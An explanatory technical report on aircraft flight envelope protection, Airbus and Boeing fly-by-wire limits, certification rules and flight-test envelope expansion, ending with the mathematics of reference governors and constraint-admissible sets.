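# Flight envelope protection and reference governors: keeping a controller where it is known to work

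## What is a flight envelope, and what makes an operating region validated?

A flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles of attack, load factors and altitudes in which a crew may fly an aircraft. Flight envelope protection is a function of the flight control computers that stops or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside that range. A reference governor does a similar job for feedback controllers in general. It changes the target value a controller receives, but only when the original target would cause the system to violate a limit. Both are useful because engineers test a controller, or prove things about it, over a limited set of conditions, called its validated region. Outside that region, there is much less reason to trust the controller. More recently, researchers have tried to build similar guards for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

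### Lift, stall and load factor

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle. The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the chord line, a straight line from the wing's leading edge to its trailing edge. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, and an aircraft pulling out of a dive can have a high angle of attack with its nose well down. The FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the lift equation as

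L = C_L × ½ρV²S

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle of attack. Doubling the speed gives four times the lift. In level flight lift has to equal weight, so an aircraft that slows down must raise its angle of attack to make up the difference. The FAA's illustration has the same aircraft flying level at 3° when fast, 6° at cruise and 12° when slow.

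Increasing the angle of attack raises lift only up to a point. For the wing section that the FAA plots, the lift coefficient climbs until the angle of attack reaches 20°, then falls steeply because the smooth flow over the wing separates. This is a stall, and the angle at which it begins is the critical angle of attack. In practice, the start of a stall can be less distinct. According to Airbus' *Stall Tests*, buffeting near the stall may become severe enough to deter the crew from pulling back any further, and test teams then take the onset of that buffeting as the stall. For a given configuration, such as a flap setting, the stall angle varies only with Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound.

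Load factor is lift divided by weight, n = L/W, expressed in g. Straight and level flight is 1 g. In a level turn at bank angle φ, only the vertical part of the lift supports the weight, so the wing must produce more lift, and n = 1/cos φ. A 60° bank takes 2 g, and an 80° bank takes 5.76 g. Pulling up from a dive also raises the load factor, because the wing must bend the flight path upwards as well as support the weight.

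Load factor and stall are linked, and Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a university textbook chapter, derives the link in one line. At the edge of the stall the lift coefficient has reached its maximum, C_Lmax. Setting the lift available there equal to the lift required, nW, and solving for speed gives

V_stall at n g = √(2nW / (ρ S C_Lmax)) = √n × V_stall at 1 g

Stall speed grows with the square root of load factor. At 2 g, the load factor in a level turn at 60° of bank, it is 1.41 times its level-flight value, so an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight stalls at about 71 knots in the turn. At 4 g it stalls at 100 knots. A pilot who watches only the airspeed indicator can therefore stall at a speed that was safe a moment earlier. The FAA attributes many accidents to such stalls, in steep turns or abrupt pulls near the ground.

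### The diagram of speed and load factor

Engineers draw these limits on one chart, the V–n diagram (the FAA writes Vg), with speed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The FAA's example is a light aircraft that stalls at 64 mph in level flight. The left edge of its envelope is a curve that starts at zero and steepens through 1 g at 64 mph and 2 g at 92 mph. This curve is the square-root rule plotted with speed on the horizontal axis, although the FAA's 92 mph is slightly above the 90.5 mph that the rule gives. The aircraft cannot fly above the curve, because the wing stalls first. A flat line across the top marks the structural limit of 4.4 g, and a vertical line on the right marks 225 mph, the speed the pilot must never exceed. A shallower version of the same shape lies below zero, for negative load factors.

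The stall curve meets the 4.4 g line at the manoeuvring speed, which is 137 mph in the FAA's figures. Below that speed, a hard pull stalls the wing before it can overload the structure. Embry-Riddle warns that a severe enough gust can still do damage, and the FAA notes elsewhere in the same chapter that this protection does not cover repeated full control inputs, or full inputs about more than one axis at once. The FAA's statement that no combination of manoeuvre and gust can do damage below this speed is therefore too strong.

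The diagram is also a design requirement. *Flight maneuvering envelope*, the US rule for large aeroplanes in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on or inside the boundary. For airliners, the regulations set the limits at no less than +2.5 g and, up to cruising speed, −1 g. The structure must carry these limit loads without harmful permanent deformation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires it to support the ultimate load, which is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5, for at least three seconds. The load-factor rule is relevant to envelope protection because it lets a manufacturer design for lower load factors if the aircraft has features that make it impossible to exceed them in flight.

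Each diagram holds for one weight and one altitude, so an aircraft has many of them, and its envelope shifts as it burns fuel.

### A feedback controller and its limits

Underfloor heating is a convenient example of feedback, because it is slow enough to follow. The owner sets the thermostat to 21 °C. That setting is the reference, the target value. A sensor measures the room, and the controller compares the reading with the reference and opens or closes a hot-water valve. The water warms the concrete floor, the floor warms the room, and the new reading goes back to the controller. This circuit is the closed loop. The state is whatever one must know now in order to work out what happens next. Here it is two numbers, the temperature of the room and the temperature of the floor. With x for the state and r for the reference, and leaving disturbances such as the weather aside, the closed loop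 is a rule for getting from one moment to the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

A constraint is a limit that some part of the system must stay within. Suppose the floor has a wooden surface that warps above 27 °C. The room is at 15 °C, and the owner turns the thermostat up to 23 °C. The controller opens the valve fully, and the floor passes 27 °C long before the room reaches 23 °C. The target itself was acceptable, because a floor at 26 °C may be enough to hold the room at 23 °C once it is there. Whether a command is safe therefore depends on the state of the system when the command arrives, as well as on the command.

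In an aircraft, the state includes speed, angle of attack and rate of rotation. The pilot or autopilot supplies the reference, and the constraints are the limits of the flight envelope.

### Three boundaries

People use "the envelope" loosely for at least three boundaries, and they can lie in quite different places.

The physical boundary is where the physics changes or the structure fails, such as at stall or flutter. Flutter is an oscillation in which the airflow adds energy to the structure's motion faster than damping removes it.

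Regulators draw the certified boundary inside that. In the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) rules for large aeroplanes, a companion rule to *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations* covers the maximum operating speed, which crews may not deliberately exceed. The manufacturer must set this speed far enough below the design or demonstrated dive speed that accidentally reaching dive speed is highly improbable. For altitude, temperature and wind, the certified extremes are those at which the manufacturer showed that the aircraft complies with the rules.

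The tested boundary is the edge of the region in which someone has actually tried the controller or checked the model behind it. It can fall well short of the physical boundary or lie beyond it. For example, *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) reports that NASA's X-56A, a small remotely flown aircraft with very flexible wings, begins to flutter at 111 to 114 knots, depending on fuel. The team flew it to 120 knots using active feedback control to damp the oscillation, so they have flight data showing that the controller makes this otherwise unstable region flyable.

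Envelope protection can obstruct testing. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), written by a group of manufacturers and regulators, addresses a conflict in the rules. Test pilots must show that an aircraft handles acceptably at its demonstrated dive speed, but if they cannot override the high-speed protection, the computers may hold the aircraft below that speed. A rare, violent gust could still push it there in service. The manufacturers wanted only limited tests in this region. They expected such excursions to last a few seconds, and they pointed out that an aircraft with altered control software differs from the one airlines fly. The FAA's representative preferred to take the risk in flight tests, where crews can manage it, rather than encounter it unexpectedly in service. The group eventually agreed that test crews should be able to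 disable or modify the protection. The FAA's position was stronger, because protection that keeps a system inside its region also prevents anyone from learning what happens just outside it, where disturbances can still push the system.

### How flight testing enlarges the tested region

Test teams call the process envelope expansion. On the X-56A it took 31 flights to go from 60 to 120 knots. Schaefer and colleagues raised the speed in steps of 10 knots, and in steps of 5 once they were within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed they went through a set order of tests before clearing the next:

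1. A quarter-second flick of the outboard control surfaces set the aircraft oscillating, and engineers on the ground estimated how quickly the motion died away. They went on only if the damping ratio exceeded 0.04.
2. The pilot flew set changes of flight path and bank, and judged whether the response was quick, well damped and predictable.
3. The flight computer injected a mixture of frequencies into the control system, to measure how much error in gain and timing the loop could stand before going unstable. If the margins were too thin, or looked likely to be too thin at the next speed, the team retuned the controller.
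4. More injected signals gave the data for an updated model of the aircraft, and with it a fresh prediction of the flutter speed.

Predictions made from slow flight alone were badly off, but an estimate made from 10 knots away came within 1 knot. This supports taking small steps, since the model is more accurate close to points the team has already flown. Small steps do not remove the risk of the first point, however. Lockheed Martin lost the other X-56A on its first take-off with the flexible wings.

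NASA's supersonic X-59 has gone through the same process in 2026. Before its second flight, project manager Cathy Bahm told NASA that the team would start at a condition from the first flight, to check the aircraft after maintenance, and then try "a little higher and faster". By late April, the X-59 had made nine flights and reached about Mach 0.95 and about 43,000 feet, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026). On 12 June it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). The 25th flight followed on 21 August, and NASA (2026) describes every flight as a check on the team's models and predictions. The expansion need not run evenly outwards. Bahm said in remarks carried by Newswav's *NASA’s X-59 Advances Flight Testing Across All Speeds And Altitudes* that the team flew high and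 fast early, to investigate the riskier part of the envelope, and tested lower and slower flight afterwards.

How far testing goes depends on the hazard. Tech Briefs describes the traditional edge of the envelope as the point where the engines cannot push the aircraft any faster, or where damping trends suggest that flutter may be near, with a 15% margin. For stalls, Airbus test crews deliberately go past the edge. They stall an aircraft hundreds of times during development and certification, and use the results to set the safe envelope and the angles at which its protections act.

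Testing yields results at a finite number of points. To call the region between those points validated, engineers must assume that the aircraft behaves smoothly there, and they rely on the model to justify that assumption. The assumption applies only to the aircraft they tested, with its particular wings, loading and software.

### Two ways to fail outside the region

A controller that leaves its validated region may lose control because its corrections can stop working or make matters worse. Stall is an example. Below the critical angle of attack, raising the nose adds lift, so a controller can rely on this to hold height. Above that angle, raising the nose reduces lift and the aircraft sinks, and a controller that does not allow for the change will raise the nose further.

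A controller may also keep the system under control but steer it to the wrong target. Suppose a heating installer fitted the room sensor in winter, and in spring the sun falls on it. The sensor reads 21 °C when the room is at 16 °C. The controller holds that reading without oscillation or any error it can detect, but the room stays too cold. A better controller would just hold the wrong temperature more precisely. A guard on the floor temperature would not help either, since the floor is nowhere near its limit.

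Engineers can usually detect loss of control in the quantities they already measure, as an oscillation grows or the system approaches a limit. Those measurements may not reveal that the target itself is wrong, and detecting that requires some independent knowledge of what the system was supposed to achieve.

### What a guard must have

To keep a controller inside its region, a guard needs a boundary it can measure, a way to predict a crossing, the authority to prevent it, and a safe action to fall back on.

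Angle of attack is a better guide to the stall than airspeed. Stall speed changes with load factor and weight, while the critical angle of attack is nearly constant for a given configuration and Mach number. Airbus therefore bases its stall protection on angle of attack.

A guard needs to predict because a system can keep changing after its input is cut off. By the time the wooden floor reaches its 27 °C limit, the concrete under it holds enough heat to warm it further, even with the valve shut. The guard must therefore act before the system reaches the boundary. To do so it needs a model of the closed loop, and that model has its own validated region.

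To have authority, the guard must be able to overrule whoever gives the command, and the machine must have enough physical power to carry out the correction. High-speed protection can override a pilot's command to dive, but it cannot prevent a gust.

The fallback must lie inside the validated region, and the system must be able to stay there, ideally within a set of states that it never leaves once inside (a positively invariant set, in control theory). For the heating, leaving the thermostat where it was is usually enough. An aircraft cannot stop and wait, so its fallback from an approaching stall is to ease the pull on the controls and let the angle of attack fall. Close to the ground, this can require more height than the aircraft has.

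## How do fly-by-wire protections limit angle of attack and load factor?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers and electrical wiring replace the mechanical linkage between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces. The computers calculate how far to move each surface and can apply limits as they do. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire into wide use with the A320 in 1988, and all its later airliners have envelope protection.

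A control law is the rule the computers use to turn stick movements into surface movements. Airbus airliners have a normal law with all the protections, and an alternate law and a direct law for use after failures. The figures below are mostly for the A330 and A340, and come from the 2005 Airbus training manual, which Albright (2015) excerpts.

### What the stick commands

In a mechanically controlled aircraft, pulling back on the controls raises the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail, by a corresponding amount. In normal law, pulling back on the sidestick commands a load factor, and the computers move the elevator as far as needed to produce it. When the pilot releases the sidestick, the computers hold 1 g and the aircraft keeps to its flight path. They also trim the aircraft by repositioning the whole horizontal stabiliser so that the elevator does not have to stay deflected.

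The stick position is a reference in a feedback loop, and the simplest way to limit the aircraft is to limit that reference. If full back stick corresponds to 2.5 g, the pilot cannot command 3 g.

Load factor alone would be an awkward thing to command at low speed. Bending the flight path at a rate γ̇ changes the load factor by Vγ̇/g, so a path that curves upwards at 1° per second adds 0.44 g at 480 knots but only 0.11 g at 120 knots. Airbus therefore blends in the pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, write the blended quantity as

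C* = (V/g) × θ̇ + n

where θ̇ is the pitch rate and n the load factor at the pilot's seat. According to the manual, the aircraft responds to the stick with a pitch rate at low speed and with g at high speed.

### Total load factor or an increment?

The computers limit the load factor to between −1 g and +2.5 g in the clean configuration, with flaps and slats retracted, and to between 0 g and +2 g with either extended. These figures could be totals or increments on the 1 g of level flight (Δn = n − 1). If they are increments, the upper limit of 2.5 g is 3.5 g in total.

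The load factor limits are totals that include the 1 g of level flight. The manual equates 2.5 g with a level turn at 67° of bank, and 1/cos 67° is 2.56. If 2.5 g were an increment, the matching bank would be 73°. The lower limit of 0 g with flaps extended must also be a total, since an increment of zero would prevent the pilot from going below 1 g to push the nose down. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350 also use totals, since they require that the pilot be able to reach 0 g from level flight.

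Lombaerts and colleagues give the load factor limits for the clean configuration as Δn = −1 g and Δn = 2.5 g, although their equations define Δn as n − 1. The journal version (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2017) repeats this notation. Taken literally, the upper limit would allow a pilot to pull 3.5 g in an aircraft with a structural limit of 2.5 g, so the notation is almost certainly a mistake.

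The Airbus limiter caps load factor at 2.5 g, well below the point where the structure should break. Aviation Today (1999) pointed out that, with a 50% safety factor, the airframe should withstand about 3.8 g, and that the wing can produce more than 2.5 g in part of the envelope, but Airbus does not let the pilot use that margin.

### The angle-of-attack thresholds

A load-factor limit cannot prevent a stall at low speed, because the wing reaches its critical angle of attack before it produces 2.5 g. To prevent such a stall, the computers use three angle-of-attack thresholds.

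The lowest angle-of-attack threshold is alpha prot. The manual describes an aircraft in level flight with the engines at idle and the autothrust off. As the aircraft slows, its angle of attack rises and the computers keep trimming nose-up to hold the flight path. At alpha prot the automatic trim stops. If the pilot leaves the stick alone, the aircraft descends gently and stays at alpha prot. To hold height, the pilot has to keep pulling back on the stick, which is a sign that the trim has stopped.

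Above alpha prot the stick also changes its function, and commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French accident investigators, describes the relation as proportional. With the stick at neutral the computers hold an angle close to alpha prot, and with the stick fully back they hold alpha max, which the command cannot exceed. For a stick pulled back by a fraction s of its full travel, a straight line between those two points gives

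α commanded = α prot + s × (α max − α prot)

Alpha max is the ceiling. It lies just short of the stall, and at alpha max the pilot can still make gentle turns.

Alpha floor lies between the other two thresholds. When the angle of attack reaches it, the autothrust system applies full take-off thrust, whatever the position of the thrust levers. Without more thrust, an aircraft that is at its angle-of-attack limit and too slow to support its weight can only descend. Alpha floor does not operate in every situation, and a pilot who disconnects the autothrust while holding the stick fully back may bring the aircraft to alpha max.

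Angle-of-attack protection can engage without the crew recognising it. In July 2012 an Air France Airbus A321 flying towards Paris levelled off at 4,000 feet with the autopilot on, the autothrust off and the engines at idle. The autopilot held the height by raising the nose, and the speed fell. Both pilots were looking outside for another aircraft. At 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew could select, the protection engaged and the autopilot disconnected. Two seconds later the pilot added thrust, and for about ten seconds he pulled the stick back, by up to three quarters of its travel. The aircraft still sank at about 1,000 feet per minute because the permitted angle of attack could not produce enough lift at that speed. It lost 160 feet before thrust built up.

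A few seconds later the pilot pushed forward to check the rising nose, and this switched the protection off without his knowing. According to BEA, the protection disengages if the pilot

- pushes the stick through more than half of its forward travel;
- pushes it for at least one second with the angle of attack below alpha max; or
- pushes it or leaves it at neutral for at least half a second with the angle below alpha prot.

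The protection prevented a stall and kept the height loss small, but the pilot never identified it. A striped band on the speed scale shows when the protection is active, but it has no dedicated sound. BEA's list of causes included inadequate training in recognising the protection.

### How test crews set the thresholds

The stall tests described earlier give the starting values for the angle-of-attack limits. Crews find the stall angle and look for bad behaviour as the aircraft approaches it, such as the nose pitching up or a wing dropping. Airbus considers both when it sets alpha prot, alpha floor and alpha max.

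Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* describes the next step, in which crews fly steady and abrupt manoeuvres at low Mach number to check that the protection holds without sacrificing performance. A low angle-of-attack limit would make a stall very unlikely but would leave the pilot less lift for avoiding a mountain. Airbus wants the pilot to be able to pull the stick fully back in an emergency and hold it there.

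The usable angle of attack falls at high Mach number. Air speeds up as it passes over the top of the wing, and in fast subsonic flight it becomes supersonic there. The supersonic region ends in a shock wave, where the pressure rises abruptly and can separate the flow from the wing. Higher speed and higher angle of attack both strengthen the shock, so at higher speeds the flow separates and the wing begins to buffet at a smaller angle.

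Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes two stages of testing. Crews first find the angle-of-attack limit in direct law, without the protection, at Mach numbers up to the maximum operating value. They then fly the same range in normal law, up to full back stick, and adjust the protection so that the aircraft stays within the limit. At high Mach number, Airbus sets the limit where mild buffeting starts, well before it becomes severe enough to deter the crew.

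These thresholds are fixed in advance, and Lombaerts and colleagues object that they take no account of damage or ice. Ice on the wing can reduce the true stall angle below alpha max, in which case the limiter would allow a stall. Regulators require manufacturers to verify that the protection copes with the lower stall angle in icing conditions, so the objection applies only to damage and to ice worse than the certification standard assumes.

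### Which limit acts at which speed

How the two limits divide the work depends on speed. Take an aircraft that at alpha max can just support its weight at 120 knots, its 1 g minimum speed. By the square-root rule for stall speed, with alpha max in place of the stall angle, the highest load factor the wing can deliver at a speed of V knots is

n = (V / 120)²

Setting n to 2.5 gives V = 120 × √2.5, or about 190 knots. The table shows what happens when a pilot pulls the stick fully back at various speeds in the clean configuration. It leaves out Mach effects and the small contribution of thrust to lift.

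| Speed (knots) | Load factor available at alpha max | Load factor the pilot gets | Limit that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.0 g | 1.0 g | Angle of attack |
| 150 | 1.6 g | 1.6 g | Angle of attack |
| 170 | 2.0 g | 2.0 g | Angle of attack |
| 190 | 2.5 g | 2.5 g | Both |
| 220 | 3.4 g | 2.5 g | Load factor |
| 250 | 4.3 g | 2.5 g | Load factor |

An emergency pull-up can reach both limits. Suppose a ground-proximity warning sounds at 250 knots, and the pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there. The load-factor limit acts first, at 2.5 g. If the climb and the extra drag slow the aircraft below 190 knots, the angle-of-attack limit takes over, and the load factor falls to 1.6 g by 150 knots. The pilot can keep the stick fully back throughout. Without the limits, the pilot would have to judge the pull by feel. In Airbus' experience, airline pilots, who rarely fly by g, pull hesitantly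 at first and then too hard.

Configuration and altitude both change the crossing point. With flaps extended, the load-factor limit is 2 g. If the minimum speed fell to 100 knots, the crossing point would be 141 knots. At high altitude, the buffet limit raises the minimum speed. If it rose to 200 knots, the crossing point would be 316 knots. That can exceed an airliner's maximum permitted speed at cruising altitude, in which case the angle-of-attack limit would apply throughout the speed range.

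*A320 Flight Control Laws*, a summary for pilots, gives the angle-of-attack limit priority over all other protections when they conflict. This priority is almost unavoidable, because a wing past its critical angle cannot achieve the load factor or flight path that another protection might command.

### Pitch, bank and speed

In normal law, the computers also limit pitch attitude to 30° nose-up, or 25° at low speed, and 15° nose-down. They begin to slow the rotation 5° before the limit so that the aircraft does not overshoot it.

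Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate. If the pilot lets go at a bank angle of up to 33°, the aircraft holds that angle. If the pilot lets go at a steeper angle, it rolls back to 33°. Even with the stick fully over, the aircraft will not bank past 67°, or 45° when the angle-of-attack or high-speed protection is active. A level turn at 45° needs 1.4 g, which the aircraft in the example could sustain only above 143 knots.

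An aircraft in a dive can keep gaining speed after the pilot stops pushing, so high-speed protection must do more than limit the pilot's command. Above the maximum operating speed, the computers add a nose-up command of up to 1.75 g to the pilot's command. If the pilot keeps pushing, the computers smoothly reduce the stick's nose-down authority, which reaches zero at about 16 knots above the maximum. The aircraft still overshoots, but it should stay below its design dive speed. According to the FAA, holding an A350's stick fully forward causes its speed to settle 10 knots below the design dive speed, and releasing the stick brings the aircraft back below its maximum operating speed.

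### What the aircraft loses after failures

Normal law needs working computers, actuators and sensors. The computers compare duplicate sensors to reject a faulty one, and Airbus designs the system so that all protections survive any single failure. Several failures together can remove some or all protections. *Flight Control Laws*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists the loss of two hydraulic systems or two engines as examples of failures that can degrade the controls. The A330/A340 manual gives the following scheme.

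| Protection | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Limit at alpha max | Stall warning only | Stall warning only |
| Load factor | Limit | Limit | None |
| Pitch attitude | Limit | None | None |
| High speed | Automatic nose-up command | Overspeed warning only | Overspeed warning only |
| Bank angle | Limit | Limit in one version, none in the other | None |

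Alternate law typically follows a double failure. Pitch control feels much as it did before, and the load-factor limit stays. One likely reason is that accelerometers can measure load factor without airflow data, which stall and overspeed protection need. Depending on the failure, the aircraft enters one of two versions of alternate law. The first keeps normal roll control and the bank limit, while the second connects the stick directly to the roll surfaces and has no bank limit. Lombaerts and colleagues describe only the second version when they write that alternate law loses bank protection.

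Most triple failures, such as the loss of all three air data references, put the aircraft in direct law. The elevator then moves in proportion to the stick, as in a conventional aircraft, and the pilot has to trim by hand. If the computers also fail, the crew can keep the aircraft stable with the rudder and the pitch trim wheel while they try to restore a control law.

The load-factor limit that remains in alternate law does not prevent a low-speed stall. In the example, a pilot in alternate law who pulls fully back at 150 knots will stall the wing at roughly 1.6 g, and the limiter will not act because the load factor never reaches 2.5 g. The same movement would have been safe in normal law. Airbus therefore tells crews that they may pull fully back in an emergency and rely on the protection, but that they must start the stall recovery at once at any sign of a stall, since a stall warning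 may mean that the aircraft has reverted to an unprotected law. To follow both instructions, crews need to know which law is active. In 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled an A330 in alternate law and did not recover.

### What regulators require

Regulators wrote most of their rules for aircraft without such limiters. When a new design has a feature the rules do not cover, the FAA issues special conditions, which are extra requirements for that aircraft type.

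For load factor, the special conditions mainly protect the pilot's authority. In a conventional aircraft, only the size and travel of the elevator limit how hard the pilot can pull, so over much of the envelope the pilot can exceed the structure's design load. The FAA noted that some pilots had come to rely on this excess in emergencies such as avoiding a collision. A limiter removes the excess, so the FAA sets a minimum for the limit. The limiter must allow at least +2.5 g and −1 g with the flaps and slats in, and at least +2 g and 0 g with them out. Airbus' limits equal these minimums. The structure's design load is also 2.5 g, so a manufacturer that designs to the lowest permitted strength cannot choose a different limit.

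In the example, the wing cannot produce enough lift for 2.5 g at 150 knots, whatever the limiter allows. EASA's minimum applies only where the wing can produce the required lift. The pitch limit may also stop a wings-level pull-up before it reaches 2.5 g. The FAA accepts this if the aircraft can readily reach the required load factor in a turn and its nose comes up promptly.

EASA originally asked that a pilot pushing the nose down be able to reach either 0 g or a flight path change of at least 5° per second. The second option is easier to meet at low speed, since 5° per second at 150 knots only takes the load factor down to about 0.3 g. EASA's *Normal Load Factor Limiting System* (2021) proposed that one applicant could replace the numerical requirement with a pilot's judgement that the response was satisfactory. EASA argued that a test pilot's assessment would be at least as safe as a threshold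 that can be checked in a desktop simulation. A pilot can notice a sluggish response that meets the numerical requirement, but pilots' judgements are harder to compare between aircraft, so keeping both would have been safer.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range version of the A321, require the angle-of-attack limit to prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft by manoeuvring, and to guard against gusts and wind shear at low speed. Test crews slow the aircraft by no more than 1 knot per second until the stick reaches its back stop, then hold the stick there until the aircraft is steady. They do this in straight flight and in turns at 30° of bank, with the engines at idle and under power. They then repeat the manoeuvre while slowing the aircraft more quickly, up to the maximum achievable rate without icing and up to 2 knots per second in icing.

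Boeing asked the FAA to raise the deceleration rate for icing to 3 knots per second, the rate used for the A350. The FAA refused because it had certified an earlier A321 with a similar control system at 2 knots per second. That precedent gives no reason to think that a crew in icing will never slow down faster than 2 knots per second.

The same conditions require tests beyond the limit that the protection enforces. Crews fly with the protection switched off or adjusted, up to the angle of attack that gives maximum lift, and the aircraft must show no dangerous behaviour there. An aircraft that cannot stall in normal law needs no stall warning in that mode, but it must have one after any loss of protection, unless the manufacturer can show that loss to be extremely improbable.

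The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the same aircraft set requirements for its protections as a group. The protections must not unduly restrict manoeuvres that crews need in normal flight or in emergencies. When two protections act together, they must not interact harmfully or give priority to the wrong one. If the aircraft leaves its envelope anyway, the protections must not hinder recovery.

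The FAA also accepts that a sharp manoeuvre or a gust can carry the aircraft briefly past a limit, as long as nothing unsafe follows. A hard limit therefore restricts what the pilot can command, but the aircraft itself may overshoot. Lombaerts and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Airbus pilots cannot exceed the boundaries in normal law. In their 2017 version they wrote, more accurately, that the design minimises the possibility.

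The advisory group behind the 2023 conditions also proposed a permanent rule, 25.144, to replace the European load-factor paragraph. EASA's latest proposal for amending the rules on large aeroplanes, *Regular update of CS-25* (2026), covers 20 subjects but not envelope protection.

### How the Boeing 777 resists the pilot

The FAA's conditions let manufacturers decide whether the pilot can override a protection. Boeing chose to allow it on the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a chapter by a Boeing engineer, distinguishes envelope limiting, which prevents commands beyond a set boundary, from envelope protection, which only deters them. These correspond to hard and soft limits in this report.

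The 777 has a conventional column, wheel and pedals, with mechanical links between the two pilots' controls. Sensors convert the controls' movement into electrical signals, so the pilots would feel no force from the control surfaces. Boeing therefore adds artificial forces, including feel units that make the column harder to move as airspeed rises. Motors called backdrive actuators move the controls when the autopilot is flying, so that the pilots can see and feel what it is doing.

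The bank protection uses the same motors. When the pilot rolls towards a preset bank angle, the backdrive actuator pushes back on the wheel, and the force rises sharply as the aircraft passes that angle. The pilot can continue by pushing harder than the motor, and the computers still carry out the command. The extra force only makes it difficult to exceed the angle by accident.

The 777 deters pilots from flying too slowly partly by limiting trim. Pilots in the forum thread *B777 Flight Envelope Protections* explain that below a certain speed the pilot can no longer trim nose-up. To slow further, the pilot has to hold the column back by force, and warnings sound as the aircraft nears the limit. The Airbus also stops trimming at first, so the pilot has to keep pulling, but pulling harder cannot take the aircraft past alpha max, whereas on the 777 it can lead to a stall.

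The design depends on the pilot noticing the force and overpowering it only when that is the right decision. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, Rogers (1999) argued on behalf of the Air Line Pilots Association that pilots need such an override because designers cannot foresee every situation.

Soft limits also disappear after failures. The 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes. A total loss of air data, for example, puts the system in secondary mode, where the computers still position the control surfaces but the envelope protections are inactive. Bartley considers the aircraft quite capable of flying for a long time in this mode, but airlines are not allowed to dispatch it in that condition.

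## Which commands are safe to hold, and how is the set of them computed?

A hard limit caps the command, but the aircraft may still swing past the commanded angle of attack before it settles. Suppose the angle of attack is 5°, the limit is 15°, and the response overshoots by 20% of the commanded change. A command of 15° asks for a change of 10°, so the angle peaks at 17°. The largest safe command c satisfies

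5 + 1.2 × (c − 5) = 15

which gives c ≈ 13.3°.

A permanent cap of 13.3° would not work either. From a steady 10°, the same calculation allows 14.2°, so the cap would waste lift. From 0° it allows only 12.5°, so the cap would let unsafe commands through. As with the heated floor, a guard has to check the command and the state together, so it needs the set of all safe combinations of the two.

### How a roll defeated an angle-of-attack limiter

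In the late 1970s, NASA's Langley Research Center found much larger excursions than this in piloted simulations. *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane* (Nguyen, Ogburn and colleagues, 1979) simulated a fighter configuration based on wind-tunnel tests of the F-16. The airframe was slightly unstable in pitch, and a limiter moved the horizontal tail to keep the angle of attack at or below 25°. *Control-System Techniques for Improved Departure/Spin Resistance for Fighter Aircraft* (Nguyen, Gilbert and Ogburn, 1980) describes what happened when a pilot turning at 25° angle of attack pushed the stick fully sideways to roll through 360°.

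A fighter carries most of its mass along its fuselage, rather like a dumbbell. When it rolls about its direction of flight with the nose angled above that direction, the two ends of the dumbbell tend to swing outwards, and this pitches the nose up. At roll rate p and angle of attack α, the nose-up moment is

M = ½ (I_z − I_x) p² sin 2α

where I_z and I_x are the aircraft's moments of inertia in yaw and roll. Doubling the roll rate quadruples the moment, while the tail's power to push the nose down falls as the aircraft slows. In the simulation the angle of attack passed 30° with the tail already at full nose-down deflection. The pilot lost control about three quarters of the way round, and the angle peaked at 68°.

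Nguyen and colleagues solved this by limiting the roll rate too. The permitted rate depended on the dynamic pressure (½ρV²), the angle of attack, the tail deflection and the roll rate itself. They also restricted the pilot's use of the rudder in such rolls, and made the tail push the nose down as the roll rate built up. When they repeated the full-stick roll, the angle of attack did not exceed 25°.

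A second manoeuvre defeated even the modified system. The pilot climbed steeply until the speed dropped to about 35 knots, then let the aircraft fall. The airflow was too slow for the tail to stop the angle of attack from rising, and the aircraft settled into a stable deep stall at about 60°. The limiter then held the tail fully nose-down whatever the pilot did with the stick, which made recovery impossible. The team added a mode that disconnects the limiter, so the pilot can rock the nose up and down until the aircraft swings out of the stall.

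The limiter acted on angle of attack, but whether it could hold 25° also depended on roll rate and airspeed. A guard's model therefore has to cover the whole state.

### The constraint-admissible set

The standard model of a closed loop is linear and advances in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B v(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D v(t)

Here x is the state, and v is the command the controller receives, which may differ from the one the pilot gave. The vector y contains the quantities that have limits, and Y is the set of values those limits allow. The matrices A, B, C and D describe the system, including its controller.

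D is there because some limited quantities jump as soon as the command does. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, use the example of a position controller whose output u must stay between −0.1 and 0.1:

u = 0.917 (v − x₁) − 1.682 x₂

where x₁ is the position and x₂ the speed. From rest at position 0, a command of 0.5 is well within the position limit of 1, but it would immediately require an output of 0.46. The output limit alone rules out any command above 0.109 at that moment.

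If the command stays at v, the state is Ax + Bv after one step, A²x + ABv + Bv after two, and so on. Summing the series gives the prediction k steps ahead:

ŷ(k | v, x) = C Aᵏ x + C (I − A)⁻¹ (I − Aᵏ) B v + D v

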